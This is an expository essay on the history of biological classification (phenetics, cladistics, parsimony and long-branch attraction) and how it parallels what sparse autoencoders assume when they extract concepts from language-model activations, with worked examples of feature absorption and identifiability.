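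Despite Goodman's examples, a measure of similarity can be precise and useful once someone has fixed which features count and how much weight each gets. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky published a formula that adds up the features two things share and subtracts those that only one of them has, with weights that can change with the situation. It could account for some odd patterns in people's judgements, such as their rating North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

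Pheneticists could say that Gilmour had already told them how to fix these, since they wanted a classification for general use. This meets Goodman's demand for a context only if the different uses favor roughly the same groups. If a farmer, a chemist and an ecologist would each be best served by a different classification, one for general use is a compromise, and someone has to decide how much each use counts. Biologists could test whether different sets of characters favor the same groups.

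### Would more characters settle the matter?

Sokal and Sneath expected classifications to become stable as taxonomists added characters. They compared a list of characters to the sample in an opinion poll. If the true rate of agreement between two organisms is 0.7, the rate in a random sample of ten independent characters will typically be off by about 0.14, which is more than the gap between X–Y and X–Z. With a hundred characters, the typical error is about 0.05.

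However, a larger sample doesn't determine which formula to use. If the ten characters in the example became a thousand in the same proportions, both similarity estimates would be more precise, but X's nearest neighbor would still be Y under simple matching and Z under Jaccard. Sampling characters, like opinion polling, also requires a population. If the population is every possible predicate, then by Watanabe's theorem the similarity estimates will converge on the same value for every pair. To get any other result, the taxonomist has to decide first what kinds of predicate belong in the population.

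Sokal and Sneath based their expectation of convergence on genetics. Most genes affect several characters, and most characters depend on several genes. They therefore supposed that no large class of genes affects only one part of the body or one stage of life. If so, any large set of characters would reflect a fair sample of all the genes, and characters from the head should give much the same classification as characters from the legs. Their argument for trusting the method thus relied on a theory about genes, even though the method itself did not use a theory of descent.

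Biologists could test this theory by classifying the same organisms twice, from different kinds of characters, and checking whether the two classifications agreed, or were congruent. Insects that change form as they grow were well suited to this test. *Congruence of Larval and Adult Classifications in Aedes* (Rohlf, 1963) compared classifications of mosquitoes based on larvae with others based on adults. James Rohlf followed this in 1965 with a randomization test, which divided all the characters into two sets at random, many times over, and measured how well the two sets agreed. If the stage of life made no difference, larval and adult characters should have agreed about as well as two random sets, but they agreed less well. In 1977 Charles Michener, who had helped Sokal develop the first numerical methods, found that larvae, pupae and adults of one group of bees also led to different classifications.

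Later studies tested whether phenetic methods were at least more stable than cladistic ones. In 1978, Mary Mickevich compared eight methods on nine data sets, using pairs of character types such as larval and adult traits, or visible traits and protein differences. Mickevich reported that cladistic methods gave more stable classifications. Rohlf and Sokal questioned the study's design, and Mickevich responded in 1980 with modified methods and new results. Rohlf, Colless and Hart then reanalysed the data in *Taxonomic Congruence* (1983) and could not confirm that cladistic methods did better.

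Part of the difficulty is that researchers have to choose how to measure agreement. Suppose there are five species, A to E. One tree contains the groups AB, ABC and DE, and the other contains AB, CDE and DE. The trees share two of their three groups, so they score 0.67. A method that found only the group AB in both trees would score 1, although its trees would give much less information about the species. A fair comparison must account for how many groups each method produces.

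Even a decisive result would have meant different things to the two schools. Cladists believe that the species have one history, so if larvae and adults produce different classifications, at least one set of characters is misleading. For pheneticists, who classify by overall similarity, there may be no further fact that makes one classification correct, and the taxonomist has to choose one or average the two. Whether there is such a fact is also a question when a sparse autoencoder finds different latents from different random starting points.

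Even without convergence, pheneticists could admit that the choice of characters, formula and clustering method was partly a convention and argue that an explicit convention is better than a hidden one. Anyone with the same table of characters and the same program would get the same tree, and they could try another formula if they disliked the first. Sneath later argued that this made phenetic classifications verifiable, while classifications by descent depended on a history that nobody could observe.

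This is a good argument for publishing the data and the method, and it identifies a weakness in classification by expert judgement. It doesn't show that the resulting groups are natural in Gilmour's sense, because a program can repeat an arbitrary choice perfectly. It also doesn't favor phenetics in particular, because evolutionary assumptions can be explicit too. Kranke notes that cladists also used computers and tried to minimize human judgement.

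### Mayr's and Hull's criticisms

Mayr and Hull both thought that biologists needed theory even to begin classifying. Carl Linnaeus, who founded the modern system of naming species, gave the mallard duck two names because the males and females look so different. A program that sorted individual ducks by plumage could make the same mistake. To avoid it, a taxonomist has to know which birds breed with each other. Similarly, a caterpillar has little in common with a butterfly, and only someone who knows that one turns into the other would score them as a single unit.

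Pheneticists did not deny this. In their 1973 book, which Kranke quotes, Sneath and Sokal wrote that they wanted to measure "the expression of the genome of the organism through its life history". By that standard the caterpillar and the butterfly clearly belong together, but the standard relies on a good deal of biology. Phenetics therefore still depended on theory, although it left out assumptions about who descended from whom, the theory Sokal and Sneath most wanted to avoid.

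Hull objected more broadly to Sokal and Sneath's view that biologists should classify first and theorize afterwards. He argued that scientists develop their classifications and theories together and use each to correct the other, so there is no special reason to start with a classification made without theory. He also doubted that overall similarity was a quantity in nature that better methods would measure more accurately. The results of the congruence studies are roughly what one would expect if he was right, though they don't prove it.

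Mayr agreed with the pheneticists that similarity mattered. According to *Two kinds of natural classification, and hybrid classifications* (2010), a blog post by the philosopher John Wilkins, they disagreed over which similarities to measure, and Mayr thought theory should guide the choice. One of Mayr's favorite examples was the European malaria mosquito. Biologists had taken it for a single species and could not explain why some regions with plenty of these mosquitoes had no malaria. It turned out to be several species that look almost the same as adults but have different eggs and habits, and only some of them commonly spread the disease. A classification based on many adult characters would have grouped them all together, because the characters they shared would have hidden the few that mattered.

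The taxonomist should have included eggs and habits, as a pheneticist could point out, but biologists knew which extra characters to look for partly because they suspected that the mosquitoes were separate species. Adding characters at random might have taken much longer to reveal the difference, and weighting all characters equally could still have hidden it.

In an earlier post, *The philosophy of classification* (2007), Wilkins makes the stronger claim that any classification by similarity depends on how similarity is measured, and so on the observer as well as the organisms. This is correct, but the observer doesn't control the result. Once Schnell had chosen the 51 measurements and the method, the gulls' skeletons determined which birds came out as most similar, and the result could have surprised him.

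Schnell could not learn from the calculation why the birds were similar. Sharks and dolphins both have streamlined bodies and fins because they swim, while dolphins and bats both produce milk because they inherited the ability from a common ancestor. Phenetics counts both kinds of similarity together. Separating them requires a theory of how organisms come to be alike. Cladists based their method on such a theory and counted only shared characters that had first appeared in a group's own ancestors.

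## Classifying organisms by common descent

Cladistics began with Willi Hennig, a German entomologist who studied flies and published the theory in German in 1950. Most English-speaking biologists learned of it later, from *Phylogenetic Systematics* (Hennig, 1966), in which he argued that the branching order of descent should be the general reference system for all of biology. Taxonomists had believed in evolution for decades, but Kranke notes that after Darwin they had mostly kept their old methods and groups and reinterpreted the groups as products of descent. De Queiroz and Gauthier (1992) credit Hennig with making evolution central to taxonomy, because he derived the methods themselves from the principle of common descent.

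### Which similarities are evidence of ancestry?

Hennig's method relies on homology, which is likeness between parts inherited from a common ancestor. A bat's wing and a bird's wing are homologous as forelimbs, because both animals inherited forelimbs from an early four-limbed ancestor. They are not homologous as wings, because that ancestor could not fly and the two lines evolved flight separately, bats with skin stretched between the fingers and birds with feathers.

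Homology alone doesn't show which species are most closely related. Cats, dogs and horses all inherited hair from the first mammals, so having hair doesn't show whether a dog is closer to a cat or to a horse. Hennig therefore separated ancestral characters, which the last common ancestor of the species under study had, from derived ones, which first appeared among its descendants. Whether a character is ancestral or derived depends on the group being studied. Hair is derived among vertebrates, where it distinguishes the mammals, but ancestral among mammals.

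Counting changes shows why only shared derived characters are evidence of a group. Suppose a biologist wants to know which two of a lizard, a crocodile and a bird are most closely related. Lizards and crocodiles have teeth, while living birds have none. Crocodiles and birds have a wall that completely divides the lower part of the heart, while lizards don't. If the common ancestor of all three had teeth and no complete wall, the smallest number of evolutionary changes that could produce these characters is:

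| Character | If crocodile and bird are closest | If crocodile and lizard are closest | If bird and lizard are closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teeth missing in the bird | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heart wall in the crocodile and bird | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The teeth don't show which two animals are most closely related. Whichever two are closest, the teeth of lizards and crocodiles are homologous, and a single loss in the bird line explains why birds have none. The heart is evidence for grouping the crocodile with the bird, because otherwise the wall must have evolved twice, or evolved once and then disappeared. Phenetics counts both similarities. Ignoring shared absences, as the Jaccard coefficient does, would not solve the problem, because lizards and crocodiles both have teeth.

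Nobody can examine the ancestor, so biologists usually infer its characters from species just outside the group. Salamanders have teeth and no complete heart wall, so those are probably the ancestral states. This inference depends on the hypothesis that salamanders branched off earlier. Biologists can revise the hypothesis if other characters conflict with it, which was Hull's answer to the charge of circularity.

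In a 1985 study that Kranke describes, Greg Spicer compared nine species of shrimp using ten characters. Seven have a two-lobed appendage at the front of the head, and in the other two it is rounded. Because Spicer took the two-lobed form to be ancestral, the rounded form is evidence that those two species belong together, but the two-lobed form doesn't show that the other seven do.

Derived characters can also conflict. Mammals also have a complete heart wall, which suggests they belong with crocodiles and birds, but many other characters indicate that mammals evolved the wall independently. Hennig gave rules for reasoning about such cases but no calculation. Later cladists used maximum parsimony, which Sober's *The Contest Between Parsimony and Likelihood* defines as choosing the tree that requires the fewest character changes to produce the species we observe. Joseph Camin and Sokal, the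 co-founder of phenetics, had introduced parsimony for such characters in 1965.

### The crocodile's closest relative

Hennig wanted every named group to be monophyletic, meaning that it contains an ancestral species and all of that species' descendants. Such a group can look quite different from one based on similarity. Suppose we could measure the total change in visible characters along each branch of the tree, and found these values, which are invented for the example:

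- from the common ancestor of all three animals to the lizard: 2
- from that ancestor to the common ancestor of the crocodile and the bird: 1
- from the crocodile–bird ancestor to the crocodile: 1
- from the crocodile–bird ancestor to the bird: 6

The distance between two animals is the length of the path connecting them. It is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 for the crocodile and the lizard, 1 + 6 = 7 for the crocodile and the bird, and 6 + 1 + 2 = 9 for the bird and the lizard. A phenetic program using average linkage joins the crocodile to the lizard at 4 and adds the bird at 8, the average of 7 and 9. The crocodile's closest relative is the bird, but the program pairs the wrong animals because the bird line has changed six times as much as the crocodile line since they separated. If the bird's branch were also 1 long, the distances would be 2 for the crocodile and the bird and 4 for the other two pairs,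 and the program would find the right tree.

The traditional class of reptiles includes lizards and crocodiles but not birds, so it leaves out some descendants of the group's common ancestor. According to Vanderlaan, Ebach and colleagues (2013), in *Defining and redefining monophyly*, Hennig introduced the word "paraphyly" in 1965 to distinguish groups like this from monophyletic ones. He had also changed the meaning of "monophyly" by equating it, from 1953, with a precise definition of relationship he had published in 1950. Traditional taxonomists still called a group monophyletic if it left out some very different descendants. They could therefore call reptiles monophyletic and cladists could deny it, even though both agreed about who descended from whom. Attempts to clear up the confusion produced more definitions.

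### Mayr's case against pure cladistics

Mayr thought Hennig's method was good for working out branching order but poor for classifying organisms. In evolutionary taxonomy, a classification should reflect both descent and the amount of change since lineages split. Birds have evolved feathers, flight and a high, steady body temperature, and have lost their teeth and long bony tails. Mayr thought this much change justified giving birds a class of their own and leaving crocodiles among the reptiles.

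In the example this gives the same groups as phenetics, but for a different reason. Mayr accepted that crocodiles share a more recent ancestor with birds than with lizards. He also tried to exclude similarities that had evolved separately, such as the fins of sharks and dolphins, before judging how far two lineages had diverged. He argued that cladists used "relationship" too narrowly, to mean only how recently two lineages split, when biologists also want to know how much inheritance the lineages still share. We may learn more about a lizard's body from a crocodile than from a bird, and a classification based only on branching order doesn't show this.

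Other critics thought that cladists were replacing a general-purpose classification with a narrow one. Botanists had long divided flowering plants into monocotyledons, such as grasses and lilies, and dicotyledons, which include most other flowering plants. If monocotyledons descended from early dicotyledons, cladists would have to abandon dicotyledons as a group, however useful people found it. Fossils were also a problem, because cladists could not give an ancestral species a group of its own that excluded its descendants, even if a museum had its skeleton.

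Cladists answered that Mayr had no rule for weighing common descent against evolutionary change. Traditional classifications put humans in one family and chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans in another, although chimpanzees are more closely related to humans than to gorillas or orangutans. Evolutionary theory can explain why humans have changed so much, but it doesn't determine how much change justifies putting a species in its own family. That decision depended on expert judgement, which cladists and pheneticists both wanted to reduce. Readers of a traditional classification also can't tell which groups reflect ancestry and which reflect rapid change.

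I think the disagreement comes partly from the limits of a nested list of names. In the crocodile example, a list can group the crocodile with the bird or with the lizard, but not both at the same level. A tree diagram can show that the crocodile split from the bird more recently than from the lizard, and its branch lengths can show that the bird has changed more.

### When more data leads to the wrong tree

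Cladists had a theory of why species resemble each other, but their calculations could still fail. In *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading*, Felsenstein (1978) asked whether parsimony is consistent, that is, whether its estimate is certain to approach the truth as the data accumulate.

One of Felsenstein's cases has four species, A, B, C and D. In the true tree, A is paired with B and C with D, and a middle branch connects the two pairs. Each character has two states, and a change in either direction is equally likely. The branches to A and C are long, so a character has a high probability P of changing on each. The other three branches are short, with a lower probability Q of change on each.

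Only characters that split the species two against two help parsimony choose between the trees. If P is 0.4 and Q is 0.1, Felsenstein's formulas give these averages for every 1,000 characters:

| Species that match | Tree favored | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | A–B and C–D (true) | 68 |
| A with C, B with D | A–C and B–D (false) | 124 |
| A with D, B with C | A–D and B–C (false) | 52 |

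The other 755 or so fit all three trees equally well. A biologist might find the true tree by luck with ten characters, but with ten thousand, parsimony will almost certainly pair A with C.

Parsimony picks the false tree because both long branches change in 16% of characters (0.4 × 0.4), which makes A and C match, while the middle branch changes in only 10%. Felsenstein proved that parsimony is consistent in this case only if P² ≤ Q(1 − Q). It therefore becomes inconsistent once P exceeds 0.3 when Q is 0.1, or about 0.1 when Q is 0.01. Parsimony can mislead even when changes are fairly rare on every branch, if the rates are unequal enough.

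All four species in the example share an ancestor, so the assumption of descent is true. The false assumption, about the process of change, is that the same new state seldom evolves separately on two branches, compared with how often a single change marks a real group. A and C often share a new state that they did not inherit from a common ancestor, and examining the state itself would not show this. Phenetics would do no better, because average linkage would begin by joining B and D, the two species that changed least. They differ on about 24% of characters, while A and B differ on 42%.

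Felsenstein admitted that real characters are hardly ever independent or equally likely to change, and left readers to decide whether the conditions were so extreme that the result supported parsimony. James Farris, a leading cladist, later argued that parsimony doesn't assume that parallel changes are rare, but only avoids proposing more of them than the data require. That is a reason to prefer the shortest tree when nothing else is known, but it doesn't make the shortest tree true in Felsenstein's example. Felsenstein had already answered the complaint that the models were unrealistic, writing that to point this out is to confess ignorance, not to validate the method.

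This problem, which biologists now call long-branch attraction, turned out to matter in practice. Early molecular trees put microsporidia, a group of fast-changing parasites, near the base of the tree of organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Biologists later placed them with or beside the fungi and attributed the earlier result largely to their long branch.

Felsenstein's alternative was maximum likelihood, which chooses the tree that makes the observed characters most probable under an explicit model of change. If the model allows unequal rates, the method can account for the many accidental matches between A and C. But if the model wrongly assumed equal rates on all five branches, the method would choose the same false tree as parsimony. Felsenstein called the need for a believable model the method's weakness, and doubted that biologists would often have one.

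### Finding the pattern without assuming evolution

Some cladists tried to remove evolutionary assumptions from the method. The best known were Gareth Nelson, who studied fish, Norman Platnick, who studied spiders, and Colin Patterson, who studied fossil fish. Their position became known as pattern cladistics or transformed cladistics. *Methods of Classification* (2011) dates general awareness of the change to the late 1970s and early 1980s but traces the change itself to Hennig's original system. Pattern cladists wanted to find the groups first and explain them by descent afterwards, but they did not deny evolution.

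Until the mid-1970s, according to Kranke, cladists usually read a cladogram, their tree diagram, as a family tree. Nelson argued in a widely circulated but unpublished manuscript that a cladogram shows only a pattern of characters. If it groups X and Y apart from Z, X and Y may have descended from an unknown species, or one may be the ancestor of the other. Characters seldom show which is true, because cladists identify groups by their novelties and an ancestor has no novelties unique to itself.

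A biologist can describe the pattern without mentioning ancestors by calling characters more or less general instead of ancestral or derived. Backbones are more general than hair, since every animal with hair has a backbone but many animals with backbones have no hair. For cases where the order is less clear, Nelson proposed studying how young animals develop and treating the character that appears first as more general. A young flounder has an eye on each side of its head, as other fish do, and one eye later moves to the other side. Having both eyes on one side is therefore the less general character, and it distinguishes flatfish from other fish. Biologists can observe this change directly, but the rule sometimes fails. The axolotl, a salamander that keeps its larval gills for life, never develops the gill-less adult form of its relatives. Someone who applied the rule to it could mistake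 a recent change for the original condition.

Patterson treated homology similarly, equating it with the characters that mark out groups. He proposed three tests for whether parts are homologous. The parts should be alike in structure and position. They should not occur together in one organism, since an animal with both arms and wings would show that arms and wings are different parts. The group they mark out should agree with the groups that other characters mark out. Bird and bat wings fail the third test as wings, because hair, milk and many other characters place bats with the mammals.

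The philosopher Ronald Brady made the strongest historical argument for this approach in *On the Independence of Systematics*. He pointed out that Darwin treated the patterns of classification as already established and used them as evidence for evolution. Naturalists had recognised mammals and beetles as groups long before Darwin published. If nobody could find such groups without assuming common descent, they would be much weaker evidence for it. Sokal and Sneath had made the same complaint about evolutionary taxonomy.

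A 1982 study shows how a pattern can serve as evidence in this way. David Penny, Les Foulds and Michael Hendy built trees for the same 11 species from five different proteins. There are more than 34 million possible trees for 11 species, so unrelated patterns would be very unlikely to produce similar ones. The trees from the five proteins were much more alike than expected by chance. Common descent explains the agreement, but the researchers could measure it without assuming descent.

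The philosopher John Beatty replied in 1982 that pattern cladistics was not neutral about evolution. If characters define a group, an organism without those characters is outside it. But in evolutionary theory a group is a lineage, and its members can change without leaving it. Snakes belong to the four-limbed vertebrates, although they have no legs, because they descend from four-limbed ancestors. Pattern cladists could answer that snakes' skulls and other characters place them among the lizards, so missing legs are one exception in a pattern of many characters. That puts snakes in the right group, but it doesn't let pattern cladists say that snakes lost their legs, because that is a claim about history.

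Beatty also warned that cladistics without evolution would fall into "conceptual confusion". The biologist George Lauder argued that a nested pattern alone doesn't show that its groups are real. A program can arrange chairs in nested groups by whether they have arms, wheels or cushions, but chairs did not inherit these parts by branching descent, and a different choice of traits may well produce different groups. Lauder thought that groups of organisms owe their identity to their history. Training might play the same role for the concepts in a language model.

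Pattern cladists also had to assume that organisms form a nested hierarchy, which *Methods of Classification* calls an axiom of cladistics. A nested hierarchy describes mammals well, but it is less accurate for bacteria, which pass genes to unrelated bacteria, and for plants that arose as hybrids of two species. Branching descent explains why the hierarchy usually appears, and gene transfer and hybridization explain the exceptions. A biologist without that theory could still discover the hierarchy and its exceptions by checking whether different characters suggest compatible groups, but would have less reason to expect either.

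Parsimony raises a similar issue. Brady argued in *Parsimony, Hierarchy, and Biological Implications* that choosing the shortest diagram is a methodological requirement with no biological implications. That is a fair defence if the diagram is only a summary. In Felsenstein's example, pairing A with C is the most economical summary of the characters, but it doesn't show how the organisms are related. Anyone who reads it as a family tree, as most biologists want to, has to assume something about how characters change. Pattern cladists could postpone that assumption until after the search, but could not avoid it if they wanted to learn about ancestry.

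### What the dispute settled

Most taxonomists now expect a formal group above the species level to be monophyletic in Hennig's sense, so they classify birds as a branch of the dinosaurs. In 1998 an international team of botanists published a classification of flowering plants that dropped the dicotyledons as a formal group, because DNA showed that monocotyledons had branched off from among them. The rules for naming groups changed more slowly. De Queiroz and Gauthier wrote in 1992 that Hennig's revolution was well underway in methods for estimating relationships, and they wanted biologists to define the names of groups by ancestry as well.

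Biologists adopted descent as the basis for classification largely because they wanted to study evolution, though no argument showed that it is the only sensible basis. DNA sequences made ancestry much easier to infer, even for bacteria, which weakened Sokal and Sneath's objection that nobody knew the ancestry of most organisms. Gilmour's point that classifications serve purposes still holds. A fishing authority, for example, has good reason to keep using the word "fish", although some fish are more closely related to cows than to other fish.

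Cladists had less success establishing parsimony as the way to find the branching order. Biologists who work with DNA now mostly use likelihood or Bayesian methods, which also require a model of change. Some cladists still object. In 2016 the journal *Cladistics* declared parsimony its guiding approach and told authors who preferred the results of another method to defend them on philosophical grounds. This policy provoked widespread criticism.

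Historians disagree about how to describe the outcome. Hull's 1988 history of the dispute describes competing schools and a cladist victory. Kranke puts more weight on practices the schools shared, such as using computers to turn tables of characters into tree diagrams. Kranke also argues that molecular phylogenetics, the study of ancestry through proteins and DNA, began outside taxonomy. The chemist Margaret Dayhoff and the mathematician Richard Eck published the first computer-generated molecular tree in 1966, and Walter Fitch and Emanuel Margoliash published another a year later. None of the four had trained as a taxonomist, and most early researchers in the field didn't know about the taxonomists' conflict. Their methods later spread into taxonomy and absorbed parts of both phenetics and cladistics.

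Kranke's account explains the methods' origins better than a story of rival schools does. It is compatible with the cladists having won the narrower argument over what formal groups should represent, since the molecular researchers also wanted to reconstruct descent.

UPGMA, the clustering method that Schnell used to group gulls by similarity, now appears in textbooks as a way to estimate ancestry. The calculation is the same, but using it for ancestry requires assuming that lineages change at roughly constant rates. In one such textbook, which Kranke quotes, the biologist Lindell Bromham warns that trees built from distances are often wrong when rates differ, and that drawing a tree doesn't necessarily uncover evolutionary history.

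Other distance methods allow for unequal rates. Suppose we add a salamander to the crocodile example, on a branch of length 3 from the common ancestor of the other animals. Its distance is 5 to the lizard, 5 to the crocodile and 10 to the bird. There are three ways to divide the four animals into pairs, and we can add up the distances within the pairs for each:

- crocodile–bird and lizard–salamander: 7 + 5 = 12
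- crocodile–lizard and bird–salamander: 4 + 10 = 14
- bird–lizard and crocodile–salamander: 9 + 5 = 14

If the distances add up along the branches of a tree, as they do here, the smallest sum always identifies the true pairs, no matter how unequal the rates are. It correctly pairs the crocodile with the bird, while UPGMA, given the same distances, joins the crocodile to the lizard.

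## What sparse autoencoders assume before they see data

Many sets of concepts can fit the same activations equally well, so the set a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds depends partly on what researchers assumed before training. Similarly, UPGMA and the pair-sum method build different trees from the same distances because they make different assumptions about rates of change.

### Why the data can't decide alone

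In the 2010s, researchers working on images had a related goal, which they called disentanglement. They wanted a network to identify, without labels, the separate factors that vary across a set of pictures, such as the size and brightness of a shape. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that this is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data.

A simple case shows why. Size and brightness vary independently, and each follows the same bell curve. If we plot every picture with size running across and brightness running up, the points form a round cloud. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives each picture two new coordinates, one that rises with both size and brightness, and one that rises with brightness but falls with size. These are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so they describe the pictures as well as the old ones did. No number of extra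 pictures would show that size and brightness were the original factors. The proof extends to other distributions if we stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate the axes, and then undo the stretching.

The team also trained more than 12,000 networks. The settings and the random seed, which fixes a network's starting numbers, often affected the results more than the method did.

Like the ugly duckling theorem, this one no longer applies once there is a reason to prefer some descriptions to others. SAEs assume that an activation is a sum of directions and that few of them are active at once. Together, these assumptions can single out one description. For example, if most pictures differed from the average in only one factor, the points would form a plus sign instead of a round cloud, and only one pair of axes would line up with its arms.

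Squires and Ravikumar give an even smaller example of a tie. Suppose an activation takes only two values, u and v, each half the time. One explanation is that there are two equally common concepts, one that always produces u and one that always produces v. Another is that one concept is present three quarters of the time, producing u in two cases out of three and v in the third, while a second concept is present the remaining quarter of the time and always produces v. Both explanations predict that u and v appear equally often. But when v appears, only one concept could have produced it under the first explanation, while under the second, either concept is equally likely to have produced it. A standard SAE excludes the second explanation in advance, because it assumes that the same concepts at the same strengths always produce the same activation. Squires and Ravikumar treat each SAE design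 as an unstated choice of which explanations to consider.

### Five choices that shape the result

A ReLU latent measures how far an activation reaches along one direction, so it is active on one side of a flat boundary and inactive on the other. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, worked out which concepts linear directions can capture. Suppose a model represents the sizes of animals along a line, with mice at 1, dogs at 2 and elephants at 3. One latent can pick out the elephants, with a boundary at 2.5. No single latent can pick out the dogs, but two can together if one is active above 1.5 and the other below 2.5. Mice and elephants can't be picked out without dogs by requiring a set of latents to all be active, because dogs lie between them.

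Patterns can also be curved. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, mention evidence that models arrange the days of the week in a circle. An SAE has to cover that circle with straight pieces, and it might use three or seven of them.

How an SAE enforces sparsity can greatly affect what it finds. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active in each example. They gave four SAE designs the right number of latents and level of sparsity. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents on every example, recovered 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common. BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number across a batch of examples, recovered 3 of the 3,200 but still accounted for about 67% of the variance in the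 data. A researcher who didn't know the true directions might have taken that for a fairly good result.

The *number of latents* affects how finely an SAE divides concepts. A small SAE may have one latent for mathematics where a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B model, reports one latent for tokens beginning with a capital L and another for tokens beginning with a small l. Neither the coarser nor the finer division is a mistake, and which one is more useful depends on the question being studied.

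The *layer* matters because models move information between positions. By about layer 17 of 26, Gemma 2 2B has copied a word's first letter to the later position where it gives the answer. After that, changing the activation on the word itself has little effect, so a latent found there could describe information the model no longer uses at that position.

The *training text* determines how common each feature is, and SAEs are more likely to learn common features because reconstructing them reduces error the most. When Korznikov's team made some directions much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% of all the directions and the other designs recovered 7–9%, nearly all from among the most common. Ordinary text contains few examples of a model lying, so an SAE may have no latent for lying even if the model has a feature for it.

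### Animals, except dogs

Sparsity can also favor the wrong description. Let direction a stand for "animal" and a perpendicular direction d stand for "dog", both of length 1. A dog token has the activation a + d, and a token for any other animal has the activation a. Two different dictionaries, or sets of directions, rebuild both perfectly:

| Dictionary | Latents on another animal | Latents on a dog | Total on a dog |
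|---|---|---|---|
| a and d | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| a and (a + d)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The squared error is zero for both dictionaries, so they differ only in the penalty, which on a dog is 2λ for the first and 1.41λ for the second. The SAE therefore learns an "animal" latent that does not activate on dogs. Tilting the second direction only halfway toward a, to (d + 0.5a)/√1.25, also lowers the penalty, to 1.62λ. Training can thus reach the second dictionary in small steps that each lower the penalty.

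Chanin and colleagues named this "feature absorption", because the "dog" latent has absorbed part of the "animal" direction. They found a real case in Gemma 2 2B, where one latent was active on most tokens that begin with S. Anyone looking at examples would have called it "starts with S", but it did not activate on the word "short", which had a latent of its own.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and others trained for the study on two small models from different companies. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. The measure probably undercounts absorption because it includes only cases where the main latent doesn't activate at all and one other latent clearly takes its place. The tests covered only the first letters of words, so the results don't show how often absorption affects a concept like deception. If it does, a latent that seems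 to track lying could fail to activate on one particular kind of lie.

The resulting group excludes dogs the way the traditional class of reptiles excludes birds, but the SAE leaves out dogs only because this shortens the description.

Absorption also depends on the encoder. To be inactive on dogs, the "animal" latent has to measure a − d, which gives 1 on other animals and 0 on dogs. When it is active, it must still add a to the rebuilt activation. Costa and Tolooshams analyse SAEs that have no offsets and must use the same directions to measure and rebuild. In these SAEs, training pushes directions that are active together toward right angles. Such an SAE could not use the second dictionary, because its "animal" latent would have to measure along a, which gives 1 on a dog instead of 0.

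Another remedy is the Matryoshka SAE. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) require the first few latents to rebuild the activation on their own, then a larger set that includes them, and so on. If "animal" is the only latent available, leaving it inactive on a dog gives a squared error of 2, while a value of 1 reduces the error to 1. The loss is therefore lower when general latents stay active on specific cases.

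### When is there only one answer?

Mathematicians have long studied when it is possible to recover a set of directions from their sparse sums. In 2026 two groups applied this work to SAEs. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, whose last author led the 2019 work on disentanglement, call an SAE identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same directions and the same active latents. The order of the latents and a reversal of sign don't count as differences. They identify four conditions:

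1. The SAE rebuilds activations with little error.
2. The training data cover the range of activations densely.
3. Concepts that occur together point in sufficiently different directions.
4. Concepts occur in varied enough combinations.

The third condition, stated precisely, concerns all the latents that are active on either of two examples. When their directions are combined in any proportions, the squared length of the result must be within a fraction δ of what it would be if the directions were at right angles. The three arrows at 120 degrees in the earlier superposition example fail if all three can be active across two examples, because equal amounts of them cancel. If only one arrow is active at a time, two examples involve at most two arrows, and the condition holds with δ = 0.5.

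"Animal" and "dog" fail the fourth condition, which requires some pairs of examples to share only "dog". Any two examples with "dog" also share "animal".

Nelson and colleagues redesigned the SAE to meet the conditions. They let latents take negative values, penalized overlap between directions that tend to be active together, and replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its estimate over five steps. To compare separate runs, they measured what share of the latents active in either run were active in both. On artificial data with 4,096 known concepts, this share rose from 11% for a standard TopK SAE to 99.7% for the redesigned one. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the standard SAE scored 40% and the full redesign 38%. Allowing negative values without the other two changes gave 63%.

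The researchers blame the difficulty of training the more complex encoder, since it rebuilt the real activations better than any other version. Another possibility is that real activations, unlike the artificial data, are not sparse sums of fixed directions. Nelson and colleagues recognise that agreement between runs wouldn't prove the concepts right, and call it a bare minimum. Every run could absorb dogs in the same way, just as parsimony yields the same false tree in Felsenstein's example.

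In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that there is a true list of M directions, called atoms, and that every activation is a sum of at most K of them. They also assume that the atoms overlap little enough for their strengths to be recoverable, and that every combination of K atoms occurs in sufficiently varied proportions. They prove that no dictionary can then describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K active directions at a time, and that any dictionary with fewer than M directions in total must use at least 2K for some activations. A shorter list of concepts therefore makes some descriptions much longer.

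Real SAEs are usually too small to hold every atom, and they rebuild activations imperfectly. A second theorem covers this case. An SAE with m latents recovers any atom that is common enough relative to the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the features of smaller SAEs and add rarer ones.

A third theorem extends this to parents and children such as "animal" and "dog". It avoids absorption by assuming that a child can be stronger than its parent. For example, the dictionary of a and d exactly rebuilds a token with the activation 0.5a + d. The absorbing dictionary can't, because it would need a negative amount of a, and its closest reconstruction has a squared error of 0.125. Whether that is enough to prevent absorption depends on how often such tokens occur and how heavy the penalty is. In one of Chanin's simulations, the parent's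 strength varied around 1 while the child's stayed at 1, and the parent latent still stopped activating when its feature dropped to 0.75.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method.

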